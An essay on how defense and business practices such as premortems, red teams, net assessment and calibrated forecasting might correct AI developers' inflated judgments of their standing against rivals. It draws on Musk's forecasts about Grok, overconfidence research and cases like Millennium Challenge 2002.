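# Correcting inflated judgments of relative AI capability: practices and their record in defense and business

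## What it means to overrate one's standing, and how a correction is measured

Companies and governments that compete over advanced AI have to judge their relative standing, meaning their rank among rivals or how far ahead or behind they are. This judgment can be badly wrong, and it affects how much they spend, how early they release a model and how long they test it first.

Armed forces and businesses already use several practices that might correct an inflated judgment of standing. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. A red team is assigned to attack an organization's plans and assumptions, or to play its adversary. Net assessment offices compare the long-term strengths and weaknesses of their own side and a rival. Forecasters can start from how similar cases turned out, outside bodies can run the same tests on everyone's systems, and rivals can share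 information with each other. Judging whether a practice works means asking separately whether it lowers confidence, whether it makes the judgment of standing more accurate, and whether a more accurate judgment makes a race safer, since answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

### A developer's forecasts and the outside rankings

Elon Musk runs SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes the Grok models. In September 2025 he said that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", the rival that makes the Claude models. By July 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Musk said "I was clearly wrong" and called Anthropic the leader, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). At the time, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked three Anthropic models highest,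 followed by Grok 4.5, so Musk's view of the current standings was by then about right.

Earlier in 2026, someone posted that xAI was seven months behind the frontier. Elon Musk replied that it would catch up within the year and then lead by so much that finding second place would take a space telescope, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on the firm's composite index, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 62 for Fable 5. Musk then predicted that Grok 4.7, three to four weeks away, would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

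According to *马斯克放话* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Musk in mid-September put Grok 4.7 about level with Opus 5.0 and short of Opus 5.1. As a forecast about Grok, that was only slightly wrong, since Opus 5 had led the index in August. It was a much worse guide to rank, because the "current models" were no longer current. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with SpaceXAI fourth among the labs, behind Meta. In late October, the top five models on a revised index from Artificial Analysis (2026) all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. On November 10, Musk conceded that the unreleased Grok 4.8 would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 could overtake it within months, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

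A chief executive's public posts are partly advertising, so they are weak evidence of private belief. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, and the leading labs have stronger ones they haven't released. A model's rank can also give a different impression from the size of the gap in scores. In August, Grok 4.6 trailed two Anthropic models, but by only one or two points. Developers' own published scores are even less reliable than the index, as the gap between the Chinese company DeepSeek's figures and outside tests shows.

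### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfident" is too loose a word for errors like these. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, split it into three.

Overestimation is judging one's own performance or chance of success to be higher than it is, without comparing oneself to anyone else. A lab that expects its next model to solve 80% of a test has overestimated if the model solves 65%. Overplacement is ranking oneself higher relative to others than one should, as when a lab thinks it is first but is third. Overprecision is being more certain than one's accuracy warrants. If an intelligence agency says it is 90% sure that a rival is two to four months behind, but ranges of that sort contain the true figure only half the time, then its ranges are too narrow, whether a given estimate is too high or too low.

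Only overplacement is directly about standing, and it is the least studied under the name "overconfidence". Of the empirical papers that Moore and Healy found by searching for that term, about 64% examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. A search for "better-than-average" turned up another 146 articles. So there may be good evidence that a practice reduces "overconfidence" but none that it corrects judgments of rank.

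The kinds can also move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they fill the gaps with what they expected beforehand. Take someone who expects an average score of 5 on a ten-question quiz and gets 9. Part of the surprise must be that the quiz was easy, and part must be that she did well. Her best guess for another person then lies between 5 and 9:

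expected score of the other = β × 5 + (1 − β) × 9

Here β is the share of the uncertainty about a score that comes from differences between people, with the rest coming from the difficulty of the quiz. If β is one half, she guesses that the others scored 7 and thinks she is two points ahead. If they also got 9 because the quiz was easy for everyone, she has overplaced herself by two points without being vain. If she scores 1 on a very hard quiz, the same calculation leads her to guess 3 for the others, so she thinks she is behind even if they also scored 1. "Easy" and "hard" here mean easier or harder than she expected.

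To test this, Moore and Healy gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 quizzes each, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The table gives average errors in points out of ten. The column for the other person is calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

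| Quiz | Actual mean score | Error about oneself | Error about the other | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | −0.70 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | +0.79 | +2.15 | −1.36 |

On easy quizzes, the students underestimated their scores but ranked themselves too high relative to others (overplacement). On hard quizzes, they did the reverse. They showed overprecision throughout, as the ranges they were about 90% confident in contained the true score 73% of the time.

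The students' errors of placement did not shrink over the 18 rounds, even though they learned their own score, the other person's score and their percentile rank after each one. Managers' errors about their rank can be just as persistent. Moore and Healy expected the students' errors to persist. If the error comes from sensible guessing under poor information, telling people to be humbler does not improve their information. Students with more precise beliefs about the other person did misplace themselves less, but this is only a correlation, since the study did not assign them better information.

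Applied to AI, the theory implies that a developer should be most prone to overplacement just after surprisingly good results, when it underestimates how well the same methods are working elsewhere. A lab stuck on a hard problem should be prone to imagine that its rivals have solved it. This extrapolates from trivia quizzes taken by students who could not see one another's scores, whereas a lab can read its rivals' published scores. It is still a reason to doubt that competitors always overrate their standing.

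### The rival's half of the judgment

As the table shows, overplacement equals the error about oneself minus the error about the rival. Someone who assesses themselves perfectly can therefore still misjudge their rank. In Moore and Healy's data, the error about the other person was roughly three times the error about oneself on both easy and hard quizzes. Musk's dismissal of Anthropic in 2025 was an error about the rival alone.

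Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo named one version of the problem "reference-group neglect", in which people compare themselves with a vague general population and forget who is actually competing. In their experiment, reported in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), each player in a group decided, without talking to the others, whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. Entrants who ranked within that capacity divided $50, with higher ranks receiving more. Every other entrant lost $10, so five surplus entrants reduced the group's total profit to zero. A random draw set the ranks in some rounds, and a test of trivia or puzzles set them in the rest. Players took the test only after they had made all their entry decisions.

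More players entered when skill set the ranks, and total profit fell. The increase in entry was much larger in sessions for which Camerer and Lovallo had advertised in advance that skill at trivia would pay. Those sessions attracted people who thought they were good at trivia, and the players failed to allow for this. When asked to forecast the number of entrants, players were fairly accurate, but they misjudged how good their rivals were. Many expected entrants as a group to lose money and entered anyway.

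Entrepreneurs show a similar gap outside the laboratory. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 of them for *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). Of these, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39% gave a chance that high to a similar business run by someone else. Frontier AI development looks like an extreme case of a self-selected field, since developers choose to enter it and each has hired people who were the best somewhere else.

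Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes work in which too few people entered markets that looked difficult, so excess entry is not universal. This fits Moore and Healy's account of hard tasks. Entry is also only an indirect measure of belief. Other economists have argued that people would rather bet on their own competence than on a coin, which would lead them to crowd into contests of skill even if they didn't overrate themselves. Entrants' forecasts weaken that explanation but don't rule it out.

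*Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, comes closest to a military version. Two hundred people played the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. They could spend money on arms or industry, negotiate, or go to war. Before playing, each predicted their own rank among all 200. Ranks from 1 to 200 average 100.5, and the average prediction was better than that, so the group as a whole overplaced itself. Players who expected a higher rank were more likely to attack without provocation, and those who expected to do best tended to do worst.

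This evidence is only suggestive, because Johnson and colleagues measured players' expected rank but did not manipulate it. Men were both more overconfident and more likely to attack, so some other difference between the players could explain both. The experiment does not show whether the same players would have attacked less if someone had corrected their expectations.

### Lower confidence and greater accuracy

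An exercise that makes a developer less confident that it leads in AI corrects the developer's judgment only if that confidence was too high to begin with. People who run such exercises nevertheless tend to count the drop in confidence itself as success.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a company says "70%" on many occasions, the thing it predicts should happen on about 70% of them. The Brier score puts a number on forecasts like these. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, take the gap between that and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. (Moore and Healy paid their students by a close relative of this rule, which earns the most for an honest report of one's beliefs.)

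In a hypothetical case, two developers each say, before every one of ten releases, that their new model has a 90% chance of ranking first on an agreed outside test. The first developer is overconfident, and its models rank first only five times. Its Brier score, the average of five small errors (0.1 squared) and five large ones (0.9 squared), is 0.41. The second developer is accurate, since its models rank first nine times, and its score is 0.09. Both then go through the same exercise and lower their forecasts to 60%.

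| Developer | How often it really ranks first | Score when it says 90% | Score when it says 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 5 in 10 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Accurate | 9 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The same cut in confidence greatly reduces the first developer's error but doubles the second's. It makes forecasts more accurate for developers that come first less than 75% of the time, the midpoint between the original and lowered forecasts, and less accurate for those that come first more often. A drop in confidence alone therefore doesn't show whether judgments improved. To show a correction, a study has to compare judgments with outcomes both before and after the exercise, preferably with a second group that skipped it.

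Calibration alone is also not enough. If five labs each come first a fifth of the time, a forecaster who always gives each lab a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which will lead next. The Brier score rewards both calibration and distinguishing between cases. For the overconfident developer's ten releases, forecasting 50% each time would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.25. Forecasting 80% before the five successes and 20% before the five failures would score 0.04, even though those forecasts are not confident enough.

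Overconfidence is hard to measure from a few forecasts. A 90% forecast should fail one time in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, and a developer may release only a few major models a year to test forecasts against. Musk's record consists of a couple of misses, both of which overrated SpaceXAI's prospects against its rivals, and some predictions that are still open. Measuring how overconfident he is would require a longer list of predictions with probabilities attached.

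### Why the defense and business evidence differ

This problem is far worse for governments. Major wars are rare, no two are alike, and nobody can assign red teams to half of a set of defense ministries and compare them with the other half. The estimates behind a decision may also stay secret for decades. Most of the defense evidence therefore comes from case histories, in which someone reconstructs what leaders believed and compares it with how the war went. A commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2023) argues that states systematically overestimate their power relative to rivals, and that this helps explain why wars occur when a settlement would have left both sides better off.

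Histories like that can establish that a particular estimate was wrong. They are poor at showing how common the error is, because historians study wars that happened, which leaves out governments that judged their weakness correctly and avoided war. Historians also know who lost, which makes the losing side's confidence look more foolish than it may have been. Adding up the opponents' estimates of their own chances avoids hindsight. If each of two opponents gives itself a 70% chance of winning the same war, the total is 140%, so at least one of them is wrong, and this can be known before the war starts. The same check works for AI developers that all expect to finish first.

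Business offers many more cases than defense. Firms often enter markets and set forecasts, and the financial results are known within a few years. Researchers can also recreate the choice in a laboratory with real payoffs, as Camerer and Lovallo did, and change one thing, such as whether ranks depend on luck or skill, to see its effect. But these experiments leave out much of the real decision, because a player with $10 at stake has no board of directors, no classified intelligence and no rival with a reason to mislead.

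## Premortems: assuming the plan has failed

A postmortem establishes why a patient died. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a short Harvard Business Review article, the psychologist Gary Klein proposed that project teams conduct a similar inquiry before a project starts, while they can still change the plan. The exercise is easy to arrange because it takes half a day at most and needs no outsiders or data. However, this also limits it to what the team already knows or can imagine.

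### The procedure

Klein's version has five steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
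5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem at one very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar sustainability project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired. That would be hard to say in an ordinary planning meeting, particularly with the chief executive in the room.

*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, describes a stricter version. Nobody may talk during the writing, which can last 20 minutes, so the loudest people can't set the direction. The team can also invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. The group works out a remedy for each risk together.

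### Why it might work

In a premortem, people treat the plan's failure as a fact and only have to explain it. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight. If a leader instead asks what might go wrong, people can spend the meeting arguing about whether anything will.

The other proposed mechanism is social. Criticizing a plan that colleagues have worked on for months is awkward and can look disloyal, but in a premortem the boss has asked for criticism. Appointing a devil's advocate also makes criticism acceptable, but only from one person, whereas a premortem requires everyone to give a reason the plan failed.

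Klein describes a premortem that got people to share what they already knew. The project was to supply algorithms to military planners of air campaigns, and one team member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting. In the premortem he pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

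### The 30% figure

The only research Klein's article cites is a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins explains in *The premortem*, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so Klein is wrong to say they found that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

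*A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the mistaken version as advice to people who build machine-learning systems, and EFCOG has a variant about the ability to identify risks. The error matters here because a longer list of reasons could make a team less confident without improving its judgment.

### What happens to confidence

In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, under five conditions. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. The students who listed only cons were also looking for faults, but they didn't assume that the plan had already failed, so that assumption may account for about half of the premortem's effect.

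The students then came up with solutions, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. Klein's procedure ends with a similar step, so a team that completes it may be much more confident at the end than it was halfway through.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem* reports a later experiment in which 53 students judged a plan for responding to a security breach at a university, where everyone had five days to change a password. Some did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the premortem group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference. The fall in confidence therefore doesn't seem to need the social mechanism, although students judging a password plan had little to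 fear from speaking up.

None of this shows that the original confidence was too high, since confidence would be expected to fall even if the plan were excellent. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews many experiments in which explaining a hypothetical event made it seem more likely. In one from 1977, people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide. They came to think the event more likely even though they knew it was hypothetical. A premortem asks people to explain a failure, so it should make failure seem more likely to them too.

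In Hirt and Markman's experiments, people who explained two different outcomes made less biased judgments than people who explained one, even when the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first, as long as it seemed plausible. This suggests that a premortem helps when a team is overconfident. Such a team has presumably explained its coming success to itself many times, and the premortem makes it explain a second outcome. If a team already doubted its plan, a premortem just makes it more doubtful.

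Klein's instruction to write down *every* reason may also backfire. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) studied 227 psychology students facing a real exam, some of whom listed either three or twelve reasons why they might do well or badly. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing rated their likelihood of success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale, while those who listed three reasons for failure rated it at 6.9. Minutes before the exam, however, students who had to list twelve reasons for failure were more confident than those who listed nothing, at 8.0 against 7.0. Sanna and Schwarz's explanation is that students think of three reasons easily but struggle to find twelve, and take that difficulty as a sign that failure is unlikely.

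Their experiment also has a rare result about accuracy. The students predicted when they would finish studying and how long they would spend on it, and Sanna and Schwarz averaged the two answers into one figure in days. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing predicted 4.4 days, while those who first listed three reasons for failure predicted 1.1. The second figure was much closer to the 0.3 days reported by classmates questioned just before the exam. However, the students who listed reasons considered what might go wrong, whereas a premortem assumes that the plan has already failed. Their forecasts were also about their own work, not their rank in the class, so the exercise corrected overestimation.

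### Risks found and plans changed

A team can have the wrong level of confidence and still learn something useful about its plan. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop tested whether premortems help find "black swans", which are unprecedented, hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks. Collins describes the experiment, citing a 2016 article by Gallop and Bischoff. The experiment randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to modify a torpedo and recommend changes. The torpedo had previously exploded only on contact, and the plan would add a fuse to set it off near the target.

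The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew which surprises had occurred in the real project. A panel of senior faculty scored the teams' work without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, did better at finding the surprises from the real case, and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

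This experiment comes closer than any other on premortems to a check against reality, and it is good evidence that the technique can beat brainstorming, though it can't have included more than 25 teams. It also tested whether people could identify what might go wrong, not whether they could judge how likely it was. A team could list the problem that later causes its project to fail and still be far too confident of success.

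The nearest thing to a military trial is *Premortem light* (2016), in which 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University tackled six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, teams made fewer errors and fixated less while solving problems, and the course took no longer overall. The study measured performance, which most of the confidence studies did not, but the cadets judged their own plans and did not compare themselves with an opponent.

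Some of the benefit may come from thinking about failure, whatever the method. Two further experiments at the university compared the premortem with imagining a worst-case scenario. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. When 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, people came up with different kinds of reasons depending on the method they used.

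Records from real projects are weaker evidence for premortems than they first appear. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. They took an average of three hours each and identified 1,232 risks in total, or about 32 per premortem. Among projects that later compiled a formal risk register, 313 of the 425 entries (74%) came from the premortem. But the premortem always came first, so later reviews could add only what it had missed. EFCOG also had no comparison group of projects that skipped the premortem, and it counted the risks people wrote down, whether or not they happened.

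People don't always act on the risks they write down, either. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that were spending a year making games. The teams averaged 17.8 distinct reasons for failure, or two to three per member, well short of the twelve each that backfired with Sanna and Schwarz's students. One common worry was that the games were too complex. The teams thought of many remedies, but few teams simplified their games.

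The evidence for premortems in national defense is testimony from people who use them. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe holding premortems on US defense strategies and plans. Miller led an outside red team that reviewed military concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. They report that the team did a couple of dozen reviews and learned something new from every premortem.

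They also warn that opponents within the government can use the list of flaws to attack a strategy, that the list can leak to Congress or the press, and that participants may water down a plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They therefore hold premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and keep no written record. This is understandable, but without a record nobody can later check the listed flaws against what happened.

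### The studies that asked about rank

All the confidence ratings so far were about a plan or a person's own performance. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) also asked people how well they would do against others. They ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people online: 937 predicted the results of the NBA basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves a health goal, and 85 solved anagrams in the pilot. Some people imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

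Gandhi and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: a rating from 0 to 10, the number of anagrams out of 20 that people expected to solve, and the quarter of the field in which they expected to finish. The pilot must have used the anagram count. The health study probably used the rating, since people had no opponents. The basketball and football studies therefore probably asked people where in the field they would finish, which directly measures how they expected to compare with others.

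The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. That comparison favors the premortem, because imagining success can itself raise confidence. Sanna and Schwarz's students were more confident just before their exam if they had listed three reasons they might do well. Gandhi and colleagues also report only the change in people's expectations, and don't compare the quarter people expected to finish in with the quarter they finished in.

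The premortem had a side effect that psychologists call self-serving attribution. People who did it more often blamed their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than on their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to act on the exercise, such as by doing research or changing their prediction. People have little reason to do either if they think luck will decide the outcome.

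Gandhi and colleagues published the work in the Academy of Management's proceedings in 2022. No one else seems to have replicated it, so the evidence that premortems change people's view of their rank comes from one team.

Blaming outside causes might even be useful when a team is judging its rank, because a rival's strength is an outside cause. When competitors compare themselves with rivals, they tend to neglect the rivals' abilities, so they need to consider reasons such as "they were better than we thought." Blaming an unfair test, which is also an outside cause, only protects the team's opinion of itself.

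### A premortem on "we will still lead in a year"

Suppose a lab's model ranks first on an outside index, and the lab's managers think there is an 80% chance it will still be first in a year. They hold a premortem, in which the leader announces that a year has passed and the lab is third.

Some of the reasons people write down are about the lab, such as the main training run failing and having to start again, or a safety review delaying the release by two months. Here the exercise may bring out information that managers don't have. For example, the engineer in charge of training may know that the last run nearly failed and may never have told them.

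Other reasons are about the rival, which might have had a stronger unreleased model or found a much cheaper way to train. These are good reasons for doubt, but they were equally possible before anyone wrote them down, and writing them down doesn't show whether the rival has such a model. The group learns something new about the rival only if someone in the room had already heard something and kept quiet, as the developers did about their shortcut.

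If the managers lower their estimated chance of staying first from 80% to 60% after the exercise, the new estimate can be better only if 80% was too high, and they can't learn from the exercise whether it was.

The same problem appears if the managers forecast scores. In this invented example, they lower the forecast for their own model after discussing all the lab's problems, but leave the rival's forecast alone because they have no new information about it.

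| | Lab's score | Rival's score | Lab's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the premortem | 75 | 70 | +5 |
| Forecast after the premortem | 71 | 70 | +1 |
| Outcome if the rival was underrated | 75 | 78 | −3 |
| Outcome if the rival was overrated | 75 | 65 | +10 |

If the managers had underrated the rival, the premortem brings their forecast of the lead closer to the truth, but only by luck. They still think they are ahead, their forecast of their own score is now less accurate, and they underrate the rival as much as before. If they had overrated the rival, the premortem makes their forecast of the lead less accurate.

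People run the same exercise on whole countries. The Cipher Brief's *What Might a CIA-Tasked Red Cell on China Tell Us* assumes that by 2041 China has overtaken the United States as the leading global power, and tries to explain how. It is modeled on a CIA unit, created after the September 11 attacks, that wrote hypothetical pieces to stimulate the thinking of the president and other officials. The unit did not offer these pieces as predictions, and a lab should not treat the output of its premortem as a prediction either.

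Hirt and Markman's results suggest the exercise would work better if the managers explained several plausible outcomes, such as finishing third, staying first by a single point and pulling far ahead, instead of just the failure. They could also turn each reason about the rival into a question and assign someone to answer it from outside sources. Klein's last step, in which the manager strengthens the plan, needs some care. For a lab that has just imagined losing its lead, the obvious ways to do that are to train the next model sooner and spend less time testing it.

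## Red teams and devil's advocates

In a premortem, a team criticizes its own plan. An organization that sets up a red team gives that job to other people. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also counted groups that write alternative estimates as red teams in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), and called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". (AI companies also use the term for people who try to make a model misbehave, which is a different activity.)

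Suppose an AI lab believes it is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It could give a red team any of three jobs.

The team could play the rival, starting from the chips, staff and methods that the lab thinks the rival has and working out how to close the gap. This may turn up moves the lab hadn't considered, which can correct a mistaken view of what the rival could do with those resources. But the exercise can't fix errors in the lab's estimate of the resources themselves, because the team takes that estimate as given.

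The team could instead attack the lab's assumptions. The six-month figure may depend on a belief that the rival can't buy enough chips, or that it has already released its best model. A devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whether or not they agree with the objections, would look for beliefs like these and ask what supports them. This works well against overprecision, since a lab that finds its estimate rests on a guess ought to widen its range. The lab may still not know whether to move the estimate up or down.

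Or the team could write a rival estimate of the lead from the same evidence. If it arrives at one month, the lab learns that its evidence doesn't settle the question. Someone can also later compare the rival estimate with the outcome.

### Playing the adversary

In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. Micah Zenko describes it in *Millennium Challenge* (2015). A blue team of 350 people played US forces in the year 2007, and a red team of 90 played an adversary that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. Pentagon officials hoped to show that better sensors and networks would let US commanders win quickly.

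Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team. The blue team sent him an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender, so he expected an attack and struck first. He fired missiles from land, low-flying aircraft and commercial ships, and sent speedboats full of explosives at the fleet. Within five or ten minutes he had sunk 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

The blue team was right that it had the better equipment but misjudged what a weaker opponent could do. According to Van Riper's report on the exercise, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Blue had some warning from an intelligence summary written before play began, which noted that Red seemed to be training to hit an important US ship with many missiles almost simultaneously. Van Riper also found that the people scripting Blue's intelligence assumed Red would switch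 to cell phones and satellite links, which Blue could intercept, once Blue had destroyed its main communications, but he sent his most sensitive messages by courier.

The sinking of the fleet is still limited evidence. One run of a simulation can show that an attack might work, but not how often it would. The simulation also had a fault that stopped Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when a retired naval officer reassessed the battle without any of those missiles, the number of ships lost fell by only one.

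General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, then had the controllers refloat the fleet, because real troops were waiting to practice a landing and were available for only 36 hours. The official tally became four ships destroyed. According to Van Riper's report, the controllers worked back to that number from the ships Blue needed to carry on. From July 29 they bypassed him and gave orders directly to his forces. They told Red's air defense units to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. When Blue couldn't gather enough troops to take four islands, they scripted a surrender on two of them.

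Refloating the ships was reasonable, because ending a three-week exercise after ten minutes would have wasted most of it, and Zenko reports that the blue team used what it had learned to fend off later attacks. The scripting did more damage, because senior officers then announced that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. Kernan's command later acknowledged in its 752-page report that scripting had "ensured a blue team operational victory". An organization that restricts its red team and then counts the result as a test can end up more overconfident than if it had held no exercise.

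Van Riper gave six copies of his criticisms to senior officers and heard nothing back. The Pentagon declassified part of the report only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive (2024). But the opening attack did impress B. B. Bell, the general who led the defeated blue team. He estimates that he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands.

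Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested whether playing an adversary makes forecasts more accurate. In *Role Thinking* (2011), they asked people to predict the decisions in nine real conflicts, which ranged from a hostile takeover to a dispute between countries over water. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Students who tried to imagine themselves in each side's position were right only 33% of the time, and a more expert group from a naval postgraduate school was right 31% of the time. But when novices acted out the roles with each other face to face, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

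That is a large gain, and unlike most results on red teams, it comes from checking forecasts against events. It suggests that a lab should have people act out a confrontation with its rival instead of asking an analyst to imagine the rival's view. Some of the conflicts were between companies, so the result also lends some support to business war games, in which managers play their competitors, although Green and Armstrong didn't test any company's own games. However, the players predicted decisions rather than strength, so role-play might help a lab forecast whether a rival will cut its safety testing to release a model first, but it won't reveal how good the rival's unreleased model is.

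### Attacking the assumptions

On October 4, 1973, US intelligence agencies judged that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbors was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. The agencies had judged the two sides' relative strength about right, but they wrongly assumed that a weaker state wouldn't start a war. They thought an attack would be suicidal for Syria, so they assumed its president wouldn't order one.

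A month after becoming director of central intelligence, William Colby wanted a system that would automatically challenge any consensus. His staff tried a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, then spent most of the year studying how to make the role permanent. Managers across the agencies disliked the idea. Some thought that a person assigned to disagree would drift toward extreme positions, and that colleagues would discount objections they knew were an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissenting view that nobody had grounds to think correct. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, complained that it was rash to assume that the majority is always wrong.

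The staff also noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions that would change the least. In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal to have a senior officer sometimes act as devil's advocate on papers that were unusually important, controversial or dangerous to get wrong. No known record shows that Colby acted on it. The CIA did not set up its Red Cell, the unit that wrote hypothetical pieces for the president, until 2001.

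Even a permanent red team can fail to change anything. Alexandra Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026), Gerber recalls that the team questioned two assumptions the command's plans relied on: that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

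The planners accepted that the red team might be right but left the plans largely unchanged. They had no orders to prepare for other outcomes and no reason to make a complicated job harder. No rule required them to show the alternatives to the commander, either. Gerber proposes requiring planners to do so and to write down why they rejected a finding. Since 2015, US intelligence agencies have had to explain why they set aside credible alternatives.

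Two correct judgments don't establish that the red team was accurate, because Gerber chose the examples with hindsight and doesn't say how many of the team's doubts turned out to be unfounded. The examples do show that the problem lay in what happened to the team's findings, since better analysis would have gone to the same planners under the same orders.

The US Army opened a school for red teams in 2004, after planners for the Iraq war overestimated the Iraqi security forces and failed to foresee the insurgency. It closed the school in 2021 without naming a successor. Gerber says that many commands have kept groups that imitate the adversary but have disbanded the standing teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning. That is a poor choice for an organization trying to judge its relative capability. A plan can do well in a war game and still depend on a false belief about an ally's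 strength, because the players start from the same belief.

A Navy program to protect missile submarines fared much better. Since the early 1970s, its staff had looked for ways an enemy might find the submarines. They had steady funding, access to the details of the submarine program and the independence to criticize it. They answered to a senior official outside that program who could order changes. The Defense Science Board counted the team among the Pentagon's most enduring red teams and called it a success, but did not measure how much safer it made the submarines.

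The submarine team also had an easier question, because whether a sensor can detect a submarine depends mostly on physics, and engineers can test it. Nobody could run a test in 2013 to see how long Assad would last. Some assumptions about AI rivals can be tested, at least partly. If a lab believes that a rival can't match its model with older chips, it could give a small team the same chips and see how far it gets. The team would know things the rival doesn't, so its failure would be more informative than its success.

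### Whether an appointed critic helps

Devil's advocates have mostly helped in laboratory experiments. Charles Schwenk pooled these experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, and found that people did better when given an expert's plan with a critique than when given the plan alone. The tasks included making predictions from data and solving business cases.

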